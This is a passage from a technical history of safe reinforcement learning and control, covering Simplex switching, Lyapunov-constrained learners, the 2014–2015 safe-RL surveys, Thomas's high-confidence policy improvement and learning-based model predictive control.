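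They tested this on simulated cars on the Spielberg and Silverstone racetracks. The trusted controller steered to the middle of the road and stopped, while one of the high-performance controllers followed a racing line close to the edge. The first lap needed many proofs, but later laps needed only about 40 each. Each proof took under a second on a desktop computer, compared with about 10 milliseconds for an ordinary switching check. Trying to add more states at once reduced the number of successful extensions over 7.5 laps from 2,945 to 803, but the larger proofs failed more often, and interventions rose from 123 to 268. The model let the cars change speed instantly, which a real car cannot do.

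A larger region does not help if the high-performance controller always drives the system toward the edge. In a water-tank test by Maderbacher and colleagues, one high-performance controller always kept the inflow high. Once the tanks were nearly full, control switched rapidly between it and the trusted controller, which had to keep closing the valve.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) tested the method on real machines in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*. A small neural network balanced a rotating-arm pendulum, and a linear controller took over when xᵀPx reached 1. To avoid frequent switching, the network regained control only when the value fell below 0.1. Because the pendulum has four state variables, the region where the network could regain control is 1 percent of the volume of the ellipsoid xᵀPx < 1.

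The controllers ran every 4 milliseconds, and the slowest round trip through the neural network took 3.98 milliseconds. A strict guarantee requires predicting the next state before each decision, and there was too little time left for that. Nesti and colleagues relied instead on the ellipsoid being much smaller than the true recoverable region. They found no unsafe points when they sampled the ellipsoid's boundary and varied the model's parameters by 5 percent, but they acknowledge that sampling does not prove the points in between are safe.

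Nesti and colleagues' second machine was a rover in a corridor, with speed limits that tightened as it approached an obstacle. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, the rover triggered a stop within its 100-millisecond control period. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the speed limits took effect several times and the rover still reached the end of the corridor. Because the corridor was about two meters wide, they had made the side zones small to avoid needless stops. They assumed the network's normal top speed of 1 meter per second, but the attack invalidated that assumption. The successful run is therefore weaker evidence about collisions with the walls than about obstacles ahead, since they had tested the zones for obstacles ahead at close to the rover's full speed of 3 meters per second.

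### Who cited whom

Early work on safe reinforcement learning included similar designs. Hans and colleagues used a backup controller in 2008, and García and Fernández used one in 2012. The similarity does not show that these researchers knew about Simplex, since a backup controller is an obvious idea to anyone who wants to explore safely.

The clearest citations are in runtime assurance papers that cite machine learning, and they come late. The 2016 reachability paper cites dozens of works on control, verification and real-time systems but none on reinforcement learning. Three years later, Phan and colleagues cited García and Fernández's survey, constrained policy optimization and the work on shields. Of the safe reinforcement learning papers they discuss, the closest to Simplex is by Fulton and Platzer, who work in formal verification. That paper mentions pairing a learned policy with a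 safe fallback after deployment but gives no details.

Researchers close to Simplex had used neural networks long before 2019. Nesti and colleagues cite work by Ferreira and Krogh from 1997 and 1999 that trained networks to estimate the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which a controller is sure to bring the system to its target. Krogh co-authored the 1998 Simplex paper, and Ferreira co-authored the F-16 landing study. Their earlier work on learning concerned estimating a safe region rather than learning by trial and error.

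By 2025 Simplex was directly connected to shields through Roderick Bloem and Bettina Könighofer, who co-wrote both the best-known paper on shields for reinforcement learning and the adaptive Simplex paper, which lists reinforcement learning as a next step.

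## Perkins and Barto's Lyapunov-based reinforcement learning, 2000 to 2002

A Simplex system leaves the untrusted controller unrestricted until the plant nears the edge of the recoverable region. Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead limited the controller's available actions from the start. They designed every action to move the system closer to its goal, as measured by a Lyapunov function. A learner can then choose among these actions by any method, even at random, without a monitor.

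### The energy of a pendulum

Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced these steadily decreasing functions in the late 19th century to show, without solving a system's equations, that the system settles down. For a ball rolling on a rough floor, the function L can be its kinetic energy. The ball keeps losing this energy, so it must eventually stop, although this argument doesn't establish where. L doesn't have to be a physical energy, and for the Simplex ellipsoids it was xᵀPx.

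Where a controlled system goes depends on the inputs, so engineers look for a control Lyapunov function, which some available input can always decrease until the system reaches its target. Perkins and Barto's first example is a pendulum with a motor at the pivot. If θ is the angle from upright, θ̇ its rate of change and u the motor's torque, then in suitable units

θ̈ = sin θ + u.

The torque cannot exceed 0.225, while gravity pulls with a strength of up to 1. The motor is therefore too weak to lift the pendulum directly and has to swing it back and forth. The pendulum's energy is

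E = 1 + cos θ + θ̇²/2,

which is 0 when it hangs at rest and 2 when it balances upright. The energy changes at the rate −θ̇ sin θ + θ̇θ̈. Substituting the equation of motion cancels the gravity terms and leaves θ̇u, so torque in the direction of motion adds energy and torque against it removes energy. Once E reaches 2, the motor can switch off and the pendulum will coast towards the upright position. L = 2 − E is therefore a control Lyapunov function for swinging the pendulum up.

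If a controller always applies full torque in the direction of motion, a slow pendulum may linger near an angle where the torque exactly balances gravity and gain almost no energy. Perkins and Barto's controller halves the torque near such angles. They proved that running this controller for one second adds at least a fixed amount of energy, whatever the starting state, and that a second version with half the torque does the same.

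### Two theorems

The first theorem concerns a target set T, a function L that is positive everywhere outside T, and a fixed amount Δ > 0. Suppose every allowed action from a state outside T leads either into T or to a state where L is lower by at least Δ. Then from any state s, the system enters T within ⌈L(s)/Δ⌉ steps, where the brackets mean rounding up.

To prove it, suppose the system stays outside T for k = ⌈L(s)/Δ⌉ steps. Each step lowers L by at least Δ, so L ends at or below L(s) − kΔ, which is at most zero. But L is positive outside T, so this is impossible. With L(s) = 3.2 and Δ = 0.5, the system must reach T within seven steps, because seven decreases would bring L to −0.3 or below.

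The proof does not depend on how the learner chooses its actions, so the guarantee holds for any learning algorithm and throughout training.

If chance affects the system, there may be no action that is certain to lower L. The second theorem requires only that L has some upper bound U outside T and that the learner always has a probability of at least q of choosing an action that is likely enough to succeed. A step succeeds if it enters T or lowers L by Δ, and the chosen action must do so with probability at least p. The system then eventually reaches T with probability 1. To prove this, let n = ⌈U/Δ⌉. A run of n successes always reaches T, and its probability is at least (pq)ⁿ. The probability that m blocks of n steps all fail to produce such a run is at most (1 − (pq)ⁿ)ᵐ, which shrinks to zero as m grows.

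This bound can be very loose. If n is 7 and pq is 0.1, each block is guaranteed only a one in ten million chance of success, and the guaranteed chance of arrival reaches one half only after about 49 million steps.

Perkins and Barto distinguish five properties that a designer might want for a set T, each holding either for certain or with probability 1:

- Remain: a system that starts in T never leaves it.
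- Reach: the system enters T at some point.
- Reach and remain: the system enters T and from some point on stays there.
- Infinite time: the system may leave T but always comes back.
- Converge: the system's distance from T shrinks to zero.

The first theorem guarantees that the system reaches the target and until then stays in states where L is no higher than at the start. This keeps the system safe only if none of those states is dangerous, which may not be the case, because an obstacle on the way to the target can have a lower L than the start.

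### Looser versions from 2000

The work began with Sascha Engelbrecht, then a postdoctoral researcher in the group. In *Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Perkins, Engelbrecht and Barto (2000) compared three designs on a similar pendulum. In the first, every action had to lower L. In the second, the learner could take any action that did not raise L, and a controller known to lower L took over at randomly chosen steps. The third kept the random takeovers but let the learner take any action.

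With takeovers on 1 percent of steps, the third design ended with the fastest swing-ups, about 6 percent faster than the energy-raising controller alone, but it started out much worse than the other two designs. Unlike the switches in Simplex, these takeovers did not depend on the state, so the third design guaranteed that the system would reach the target but not that it would avoid any region on the way. Perkins and colleagues also remarked that any heuristic controller could replace the learner as the untrusted part.

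### Learning to swing up

The 2002 experiments used Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning. Each action applied one controller to the pendulum for a second, and during learning the program took a random action on one step in ten. Perkins and Barto made 25 runs of 20,000 learning trials. After each learning trial, they ran a test with learning and random actions switched off. Trials ended after 900 seconds if the pendulum had not reached the goal.

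They compared four sets of actions. The first contained only the two energy-raising controllers, and the second added constant full torque in either direction. The third contained only the constant torques. In all three, the motor stopped adding energy once E reached 2. The fourth set had no such cutoff and combined the constant torques with a standard linear controller that can balance the pendulum when it is nearly upright. The figures below come from test trials.

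| Actions available | Reached goal, first 10 tests | Mean time, first 10 | Mean time, last 1,000 | Longest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-raising only | 100% | 25.4 s | 21.0 s | 35.2 s |
| Energy-raising and constant torque | 96.0% | 70.7 s | 19.8 s | timed out |
| Constant torque only | 82.4% | 222 s | 19.5 s | timed out |
| Constant torque and linear controller, no cutoff | 50.4% | 584 s | 18.7 s | timed out |

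The stronger energy-raising controller took 24.8 seconds by itself. The restricted learner started at about that level, ended 15 percent faster and never failed. Its final time was 12 percent longer than the least restricted learner's. When the pendulum is about to change direction, it moves slowly and gains little energy, so it is quicker to brake, turn around sharply and gain more on the next swing. The first set of actions did not allow braking, because braking removes energy.

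The second row shows that including good actions among the learner's options does not guarantee success. Repeating the same constant torque can put the pendulum into a cycle that never reaches the goal, and 4 percent of the early tests failed. Yet all of the first ten learning trials succeeded, because random actions broke such cycles. Exploration is usually the source of danger, but here it guaranteed eventual success. Perkins and Barto apply their second theorem to these trials with q = 0.1. Only two of the four actions are sure to raise the energy, so taking a random action on one step in ten guarantees only q = 0.05, but the conclusion is the same.

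Perkins and Barto also treat E ≤ 2 as a safety limit, because too much energy could damage the equipment. Restricting the actions made the learner reliable at reaching its goal, but the cutoff already enforced the energy limit in the first three designs, so the restriction did not help with that.

### Noise and a robot arm

In the second problem, random disturbances kept pushing the pendulum, and the task was to keep it within about 30 degrees of upright for as much of 999 seconds as possible. One learner chose among three controllers that returned the pendulum to this zone in the same way and differed only in the torque they applied inside it. The other could choose only between constant torques and no torque. In the first test, the pendulum spent an average of 468 seconds outside the zone with the first learner and 922 with the second. Over the last 100 tests, the averages were 193 and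 203, a difference on the edge of statistical significance.

Both learners had the same theoretical guarantee. With this kind of noise, the pendulum returns to the zone infinitely often with probability 1 even if the motor does nothing. The guarantee does not cover early performance, and the better early results came from the design of the controllers.

The third and fourth problems used a simulated arm with three joints, first without noise and then with it. The learner had to move the arm to a target position while keeping down a penalty that grew with the distance from the target and with any torque beyond what it takes to hold the arm at the target. Perkins and Barto started from a standard controller that brings the arm to the target, and took a quadratic Lyapunov function from its stability proof. They added two controllers that approach the target at different speeds and two that fold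 the arm, which makes it easier to swing but doesn't bring it to the target.

They then made a restricted version of each added controller, which acts only while it lowers L at a rate of at least 0.1. The standard controller takes over otherwise, and also close to the target. This safety filter works much like the switching logic of Simplex, except that it checks for progress as well as safety. One learner chose among the restricted versions and the other among the originals.

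| Cost | Restricted, no noise | Unrestricted, no noise | Restricted, noise | Unrestricted, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, early tests | 445 | 2,219 | 458 | 1,168 |
| Mean, final tests | 320 | 284 | 327 | 308 |
| Mean, final learning trials | 353 | 442 | 360 | 474 |
| Worst single test | 2,412 | 244,510 | 2,488 | 244,580 |

The standard controller alone had a cost of 434 without noise and 448 with it. The unrestricted learner's early averages have margins of error nearly as large as the averages themselves, but its worst test had about a hundred times the cost of the restricted learner's worst test.

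Perkins and Barto stress that the unrestricted learner did better in the tests by the end of training. In the learning trials, where one step in ten was still random, the restricted learner's cost was about 20 percent lower even at the end of training. A random choice does less harm when every option makes progress. The restriction may therefore not worsen the performance of a robot that has to keep exploring while in use.

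### Other safe learners of the time

In artificial intelligence, Weld and Etzioni (1994) had already raised the general problem in *The First Law of Robotics*, which called for practical ways to stop software agents and robots from doing harm while following orders. In one example, a program told to free disk space deletes irreplaceable files. They proposed two kinds of constraint for planning programs. A program must never violate the first kind, even if this means refusing an order. It may violate the second kind but must restore the condition afterwards if it can, for example by recompressing files it has opened. Their planner assumed complete knowledge of the starting situation and fully predictable actions, and it did not learn.

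Gordon (2000), in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, addressed the call for agents that change their own plans. Each plan was a finite-state automaton, a diagram of states and permitted transitions, and a model checker searched all its reachable states for violations of a required property. The agent repeated the check after every change and repaired the plan if it failed. Because full checks are slow, Gordon proved that some kinds of change always preserve certain properties and need no new check. For other changes, Gordon developed algorithms that recheck only the affected part of the plan. One of these was up to half a billion times faster than a full check.

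Perkins and Barto cite this work but doubt that it would carry over to continuous states like the angle of a pendulum. Gordon's property-preserving changes still resemble their action lists, because in both cases the designer does the proof in advance and the learner can then proceed without checking.

In March 2002, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a symposium on safe learning agents in Palo Alto. The ten papers listed in AAAI's *Safe Learning Agents* include an early version of Perkins and Barto's paper, along with work on driver assistance, adjustable autonomy and learning in primates. One contributor rejected reinforcement learning as a basis for safe systems because its behavior is emergent, and recommended logic-based learning instead.

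A group at Colorado State University approached the problem from robust control. In *A Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning and Robust Control Theory*, a doctoral thesis supervised by the computer scientist Charles Anderson, Kretchmar (2000) added a neural network's output to that of a conventional controller. The stability analysis treats the network's nonlinear units and changing weights as bounded uncertainties, much as H-infinity control treats model errors. It produces a box of weight values within which the control loop is sure to stay stable. The network learns freely inside the box, and when its weights reach the edge, the program must find a new box before learning continues.

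In *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Static and Dynamic Stability*, Anderson, Young and colleagues tested controllers on a simulated distillation column whose behavior differed from the design model. The summed squared error was 0.646 with a controller designed for the model alone, 0.286 with a robust controller, and 0.243 with a robust controller plus a learning network. Most of the improvement came from robust control, and learning reduced the remaining error by about 15 percent. Learning without the boxes eventually achieved the same performance but went through periods of instability.

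Kretchmar's method can handle partly unknown dynamics but works only with particular kinds of learner and system. Perkins and Barto's method allows any learner, provided there is a Lyapunov function that is valid for the real system. Kretchmar, Young and colleagues published *Robust reinforcement learning control with static and dynamic stability* (2001) in a control journal, while Perkins and Barto published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

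Perkins and Barto are unusually open about how much they took from control theory. They credit Rudolf Kalman and John Bertram's 1960 survey with the observation that a system can often descend on a Lyapunov function in several ways, which leaves room to optimize something else. The main novelty they claim is applying this idea to learning systems. They cite Neuneier and Mihatsch on risk, but don't cite work on the Simplex architecture or the theory of constrained MDPs.

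### Limits and later use

Perkins and Barto acknowledge that finding a suitable Lyapunov function may be hard and that the restriction may exclude better policies, as it did for the pendulum. The method also suits only certain tasks, such as bringing a system to a target, holding it there or following a path.

Perkins and Barto's examples also assumed known dynamics, and they conceded that a program can then learn in simulation, where safety during learning is not an issue. If the assumed dynamics are wrong, the guarantee can fail. For example, their pendulum has no friction. With a friction torque of 0.2θ̇, a pendulum with almost enough energy to swing upright would pass the bottom at a speed of about 2 and lose energy at a rate of 0.35 per second, even with full torque in the direction of motion, so the first theorem would no longer apply. Perkins and Barto suggested using functions that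 descend for a whole class of possible systems, but left this as a conjecture.

The work seems to have had little influence on safe reinforcement learning in the following decade. The methods of Geibel and Wysotzki, Hans and colleagues, and Moldovan and Abbeel do not require the designer to supply a Lyapunov function, and García and Fernández left Perkins and Barto's paper out of their 2015 survey. A likely reason is that researchers used reinforcement learning mainly for systems they could not model well, for which such a function is hardest to find by hand.

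Interest returned when programs began to construct Lyapunov functions automatically. From 2017, some of these functions were neural networks trained for the purpose. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) applied Lyapunov functions to constrained MDPs, whose theory Perkins and Barto had not cited.

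## The surveys of 2014 and 2015 and their definitions of safe reinforcement learning

Perkins and Barto used the phrase "safe reinforcement learning" in the title of a 2002 paper, but in 2015 García and Fernández complained that such algorithms still had no established taxonomy. Work on worst-case learning, helicopter demonstrations, tax collection and human teachers had developed separately, and many of the researchers had not been writing about safety. Two surveys, published in 2014 and 2015, brought these papers together.

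The first survey, *Safe Exploration Techniques for Reinforcement Learning* (Pecka and Svoboda, 2014), was a 19-page overview given at a workshop on autonomous systems in Rome. It covers only harm that a learner does while exploring. García and Fernández had submitted their 44-page survey five months before that workshop and do not cite the overview. The reference lists also differ. For example, only Pecka and Svoboda cite a 1996 paper by Schneider on using estimates of model uncertainty to learn control safely.

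### A definition with two "and/or"s

García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as learning policies that maximize expected return in problems where it is important "to ensure reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints". These requirements may apply during learning, deployment, or both.

The definition is broad enough for selecting papers to survey but too loose for testing whether an algorithm is safe. It covers both a method that repeatedly crashes helicopters during training before learning to fly well and a method that never crashes one. Read strictly, it also excludes some of the methods in the survey, such as Heger's worst-case learner, which does not maximize expected return.

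García and Fernández divide the field into methods that change what the learner maximizes and methods that keep expected return as the objective but change how the learner explores. The categories overlap, since a learner with a new objective also explores differently, and they admit that constrained methods could go in either one. The division still shows an important difference, because most researchers who changed the objective wanted a safe policy at the end of learning and cared much less about accidents during it.

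### Four kinds of objective

The first kind of objective is the worst case. Besides Heger's criterion, which considers the worst return that chance can produce, García and Fernández include robust MDPs, where the transition probabilities themselves are uncertain. The designer specifies a set P of possible models, and the learner seeks the policy π that achieves

max over π of min over p in P of E[R],

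where the expectation of the return R depends on both π and p. Suppose the robot's owner knows only that the chance of a fall from the ledge lies between 0.01 and 0.05. The worst model gives the ledge an expected return of 5, so the robot takes the detour, which is worth 7. It would take the ledge only if the highest possible chance of a fall were below 0.03. Under Heger's criterion, by contrast, no positive chance is small enough.

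The second kind, risk-sensitive objectives, covers the exponential criterion and weighted sums of return and risk. García and Fernández criticize variance as a measure of risk. It can understate rare disasters, it penalizes good surprises as much as bad ones, and optimizing the mean minus the variance in an MDP is NP-hard in general.

They make another objection using Geibel and Wysotzki's grid, where reaching a goal earned 1 and everything else, including an error state, earned 0. A policy that heads for the error states as fast as possible has no higher variance than one that heads for the goals, and every policy has the same worst outcome. Neither variance nor the worst case therefore distinguishes the reckless policy from the careful one. A penalty for errors would lower the reckless policy's average, so a criterion that combines average and variance could reject it. The worst case would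 still not distinguish the two, because moves in the grid sometimes go astray and any policy can end in an error state.

The third kind, constrained objectives, includes constraints such as a minimum expected return, a maximum variance of return, Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement that the learner can get back to its start, and the legal and business rules of the New York tax system. García and Fernández think a minimum expected return suits cases where a reasonably good policy already exists and exploration must not make performance much worse.

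The last kind comes mostly from finance. In one experiment, Castro and colleagues let a learner invest in an asset that could default. When the learner maximized a version of the Sharpe ratio, which compares average return with its standard deviation, it almost never bought the asset. They suggested that other measures of risk might be more prudent.

### Three uses of outside knowledge

García and Fernández think a learner cannot avoid all danger by itself, so much of their survey covers methods that bring in outside knowledge. They group these methods by how the learner uses that knowledge.

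Prior knowledge can serve as a starting point. Recorded demonstrations can supply a learner's first value estimates, or the learner can transfer what it learned in a related task. If the related task cannot be learned safely, transfer only moves the safety problem to that task.

Demonstrations can also replace exploration. In Abbeel and Ng's work, a teacher performs the task, and a program fits a model of the dynamics to recordings of the demonstration. The program then finds a good policy for the model, and only that policy is run on the real machine. García and Fernández point out that the teacher's demonstrations limit what such a learner can do.

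Finally, a teacher can advise the learner as it goes along, an idea García and Fernández trace to John McCarthy in 1959. The difficulty is deciding when the teacher should step in. Clouse's 1997 method called on the teacher when all the learner's actions had similar estimated values, which Clouse treated as a sign of uncertainty. In a maze, however, the actions' true values are similar almost everywhere, because one wrong step makes little difference. García and Fernández's own 2012 algorithm handed control to the teacher once a state was too far from anything familiar, but they later thought this might be too late. In a 2013 version, the probability of following the teacher rises gradually as the state becomes less familiar.

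In other systems, the human decides when to intervene. Vidal and colleagues gave a wireless joystick to a person watching a robot. One button punished the robot and let the person drive it to a better position, and a second button resumed learning. García and Fernández object that people are inconsistent, stepping in at one moment and ignoring a very similar situation later.

A few methods use no outside knowledge and guide exploration with the learner's own estimate of risk. Gehring and Precup's learner picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) + wC(s, a), where w is a weight and C becomes more negative as the learner's typical prediction error after that action grows. This favors predictable parts of the environment, but the learner must first encounter the unpredictable parts to identify them.

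The table gives the main drawbacks that García and Fernández list for each group.

| Approach | Drawbacks |
|---|---|
| Worst-case objective | Too pessimistic; distorts long-term values; misses danger early in learning |
| Risk-sensitive objective | Can be too pessimistic; distorts long-term values; misses danger early in learning |
| Constrained objective | Often computationally intractable; limits are hard to choose; limits on return or variance do not suit every task |
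| Initial knowledge | Can bias the learner towards a poor policy; later exploration can still be catastrophic |
| Policy from demonstrations | Depends on the teacher's quality; gives no guidance in states without a demonstration |
| Teacher advice | Learners that ask detect immediate danger but not long-term danger; human teachers must watch constantly |
| Risk-directed exploration | Misses danger early in learning |

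No single approach covers both immediate and long-term danger, so García and Fernández propose combining approaches. For instance, a learner could estimate its probability of error, as in Geibel and Wysotzki's method, and also ask for help in unfamiliar states. The help would protect the learner until its risk estimates became accurate.

### What the survey left out

The survey neither cites nor discusses Perkins and Barto's joint work, and it never mentions Lyapunov functions. Yet their aims fit its definition well. They had designed controllers so that any way of switching among them is safe and "enjoys basic performance guarantees", which covers both conditions joined by the definition's first "and/or". The reference list does include Barto as co-author of the standard textbook and of work with Michael Rosenstein on averaging a teacher's action with the learner's.

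García and Fernández cite little of the theory of constrained MDPs. They cite a 1992 research report by Altman but not his 1999 book. They include a 2001 paper by Borkar on risk-sensitive control from *Systems & Control Letters*, but not the constrained actor-critic algorithm he published in the same journal in 2005, or Bhatnagar's extension of it.

This gap affects their conclusion that many constrained problems are computationally intractable, which makes learning algorithms hard to formulate. That is fair for Moldovan and Abbeel's condition, which is NP-hard, but a finite MDP with limits on expected cost can be solved as a linear program. Borkar had also shown how to learn the constraint's Lagrange multiplier from experience. A reader who relied on the survey could easily have underestimated how promising limits on expected cost were.

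Runtime assurance has no branch in the taxonomy either. The closest method comes from Geramifard and colleagues' work on unmanned aircraft. Their learner checks each proposed action against a model and, if the action looks unsafe, replaces it with a teacher's action that they assume is safe. This is much like the Simplex architecture, but García and Fernández classify it as teacher advice, along with methods that ask a person for help. They object that somebody must specify the forbidden states and know at least part of the model. Simplex designers had accepted the same requirements and spent much of their effort on meeting them.

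The survey cites some control theory, including a textbook on robust control by Zhou, Doyle and Glover and several papers on worst-case and risk-sensitive MDPs, but it doesn't cite work that proves stability or verifies a backup controller. One possible reason is that 21 of the 30 entries in its summary table are model-free, and proofs of stability usually need a model. García and Fernández call building models a key ingredient of further progress.

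### A rival definition from the same year

A month after the survey appeared, Thomas (2015) gave the phrase a much narrower meaning in a doctoral dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Barto supervised the dissertation at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and it cites Perkins and Barto.

Thomas starts from a policy that is already in use. Doctors, for example, treat a disease in a certain way and keep records, and a learning program proposes a different treatment policy. The new policy is safe to deploy if the records show, with high confidence, that it is at least as good as the current one.

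Formally, the algorithm receives the records, a baseline b and an error rate δ, and returns either a policy or the message "No Solution Found". It is safe if

Pr(it returns a policy π with J(π) < b) < δ,

where J(π) is the expected return and the probability is over the records it might have received. This is weaker than it looks. With δ = 0.05, an algorithm that returns nothing 96 percent of the time and a terrible policy the other 4 percent is safe, although every policy it returns is bad. Thomas warns explicitly against reading the definition as 95 percent confidence in each returned policy.

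*High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, presented the method under that name. Thomas renamed it "safe policy improvement" in his dissertation because the algorithm guarantees only that it will rarely make the policy worse, not that it will improve it.

### Judging a policy from old records

To apply this definition, the algorithm has to evaluate a policy that nobody has tried. It uses importance sampling, which reweights each recorded run by how much more likely the run would have been under the new policy. The weight is the product, over all steps, of

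π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s).

The unknown dynamics cancel because they are the same under both policies. If the old policy gives positive probability to every action the new one might take, the average weighted return is an unbiased estimate of J(π_new).

Suppose the robot has made 1,000 crossings, flipping a fair coin each time to choose between the ledge and the detour, and its owner wants to know whether it should always take the ledge. Adding 90 to each return and dividing by 100 rescales the returns to lie between 0 and 1, so a safe ledge crossing counts as 1, a fall as 0 and a detour as 0.97. Ledge crossings get a weight of 1/0.5 = 2 and detours a weight of 0. If 500 crossings used the ledge and 10 of those ended in a fall, the average weighted return is 490 × 2 / 1,000 = 0.98. On the original scale this is 8, which matches the average return of the 500 ledge crossings.

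The Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality turns this average into a lower bound. For n independent values between 0 and B, the true mean is at least

average − B √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

with confidence 1 − δ. Here B = 2, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, so the margin is 0.077 and the bound is 0.903, or about 0.3 on the original scale. The detour is worth 7, so with that as the baseline the answer is "No Solution Found". At the same average, the bound would not reach 7 until about 60,000 crossings, by which time the robot would have fallen about 600 times.

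The problem is far worse in longer tasks, because the weights from each step are multiplied together. In a gridworld with up to 100 steps per run, Thomas used 500,000 runs of a random policy to evaluate a better policy whose true value was 0.900. More than 70 percent of the weighted returns were close to zero, and the largest was 68. The lowest upper bound Thomas could set in advance was about 10⁶⁰, and with that as B the inequality is useless.

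Thomas therefore derived another inequality, which replaces every weighted return above a threshold c with c. This can only lower the mean, so a lower bound on the capped mean is also valid for the original. If all values share one threshold, the bound is

average − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √(2V ln(2/δ) / n),

where the average and the sample variance V are those of the capped values. The astronomical B has disappeared. A low c throws away too much of the return, while a high c widens the margin. The algorithm chooses c from a fifth of the data and computes the bound from the rest, since the proof requires c to be independent of the data in the bound.

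The search for a new policy needs a similar split of the records. If a program runs independent tests on 20 bad policies, each with a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. Thomas's algorithm uses one part of the records to choose a single candidate and the other part to test it.

In a digital marketing problem built from real data, the existing policy had a click rate of 0.00432. Thomas used 100,000 recorded runs to compute a 95 percent lower bound of 0.00447 on the click rate of a new policy, whose actual rate was about 0.00496. On mountain car, a standard test in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, the guaranteed method needed hundreds of runs to improve the policy. A version with an approximate statistical bound needed 50, but its error rate is only roughly δ. Thomas's first attempts, which used ordinary importance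 sampling and the Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality, had needed millions of runs for a problem with two states and two actions.

The guarantee depends on the future resembling the records. If bacteria have since become resistant to a drug, old cases will make the drug look too good. Missing evidence is less dangerous, because if the robot has only ever taken the detour, every weighted return for the ledge is zero and the algorithm keeps the current policy.

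Thomas's definition also concerns only the average. With enough data, the algorithm would replace the detour with the ledge, which has the higher expected return (8 versus 7), and would still count as safe under this definition. The definition protects the owner from a mistaken inference about the expected return, but it doesn't protect the robot from a fall. Thomas acknowledges that the return may fail to capture what people want, and cites Norbert Wiener's 1964 warning that a machine gives people what they ask for, not what they should have asked for.

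### From a family of methods to a list of constraints

Later surveys mostly followed neither definition exactly. *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2021) names the 2015 survey as a predecessor but defines safety by the inputs that a learner tries. An input is unsafe if it causes an irrecoverable loss, such as a broken machine or a threat to life, and the learner should avoid such inputs as far as possible. This definition focuses on each trial rather than the final policy, and it also covers optimization problems without a sequence of decisions.

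The view of control also changed. In *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (first released in 2022), Gu, Yang and colleagues contrast the long history of safe control with safe reinforcement learning, which they describe as being in its early stages. Brunke and colleagues had already put the two fields into one framework.

Wachi, Shen and Sui's 2024 survey groups methods by the type of constraint they use, such as a limit on an expected total or on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. This grouping can show that two methods García and Fernández would have put in different branches solve the same problem, or that two "constrained" methods provide quite different guarantees. Kushwaha and colleagues' survey, which first circulated in 2025, starts from the constrained MDP and extends it to several agents that learn together. Safety then depends on the agents' combined behavior,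 since two robots may each be safe alone in a corridor but unsafe together if it is too narrow for both.

Thomas asked how anyone can know that a policy satisfies a constraint, and stating the constraint precisely doesn't answer that question. The robot that tosses a fair coin between the ledge and the detour has a 0.01 chance of falling, which is exactly the limit. But if its owner has only the record of 10 falls in 1,000 crossings, the Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 0.049 on that chance, nearly five times the limit.

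## Learning-based control brings two communities together, from 2013

Thomas used error bars to judge a new policy from past data before anyone ran it. Error bars were an obstacle for control theorists, who wanted to learn from a machine while it was running. Their safety proofs needed bounds that always hold, but a statistical estimate is only probably close to the truth.

### Two models in one controller

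In model predictive control, a controller uses a model to plan several steps ahead, carries out only the first step, and then plans again from the state it actually reaches. The planner can account directly for limits on states and inputs, which makes the method attractive for safety.

Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues (2011), in *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control*, gave the planner two models. Their paper appeared in the control journal *Automatica* in 2013. The nominal model is

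x′ = Ax + Bu + d,

where x is the state, u the input, and d can be anything in a fixed set W that covers whatever the linear part misses. The learned model replaces d with a correction O(x, u), which any suitable statistical method can fit to data. The controller applies the same planned inputs to both models. It picks the inputs with the lowest cost under the learned model, but only among those that keep the nominal model within its limits for every d in W.

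The planner accounts for every disturbance at once by surrounding the planned path with a tube that contains all the states the system could reach. Take the system x′ = x + u + d, where |d| is at most 0.1 and |x| must stay below 1. Suppose a feedback rule halves any deviation from the plan at each step. The real state can then be 0.1 away from the plan after one step, 0.15 after two and 0.175 after three, but never more than 0.2. The planned path must therefore stay within 0.9, then 0.85, then 0.825, and so on. It must also end in a set of states where a simple controller can keep the system within the limits forever. If such a plan exists now, one will exist at every later step, because the system can follow the rest of the old plan and then switch to the simple controller.

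Because the learned model only affects the objective the controller optimizes, a bad model can hurt performance but cannot make the controller break a limit. Aswani and colleagues tested this on a small four-rotor helicopter by deliberately making the learning algorithm unstable, and the controller still kept the helicopter from hitting the ground. When the learning worked properly, the helicopter caught ping-pong balls thrown by a person. In a room with ordinary heating and cooling equipment, the method used up to 30 percent less energy than the existing thermostat control on warm days and up to 70 percent less on cooler ones.

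The drawback is that the safety part never learns, so W keeps its initial size even if the data show that the real error is much smaller. The designer also has to know W. In a simulation of a jet engine compressor, Aswani and colleagues derived it from the true nonlinear equations and added a safety margin by judgment. Without those equations, an engineer would have had to estimate W from data, and the guarantee would have depended on the accuracy of that estimate.

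### Error bars on the dynamics

An alternative is to let the bound shrink as data come in. Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues did this in *Reachability-based safe learning with Gaussian processes*, presented at the IEEE Conference on Decision and Control in 2014. Their co-author Claire Tomlin had also worked on the two-model controller.

A Gaussian process predicts an unknown function and gives an error bar for each prediction. The user supplies a kernel, which specifies how strongly the function's values at any two points are correlated. Suppose every value has mean 0 and variance 1 before any data are collected, and we then take one measurement y with noise variance s. At a point whose correlation with the measured point is ρ, the prediction is ρy/(1 + s), with variance 1 − ρ²/(1 + s). The error bar is small near the measurement, where ρ is close to 1, but the prediction hardly improves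 far away, where ρ is close to 0.

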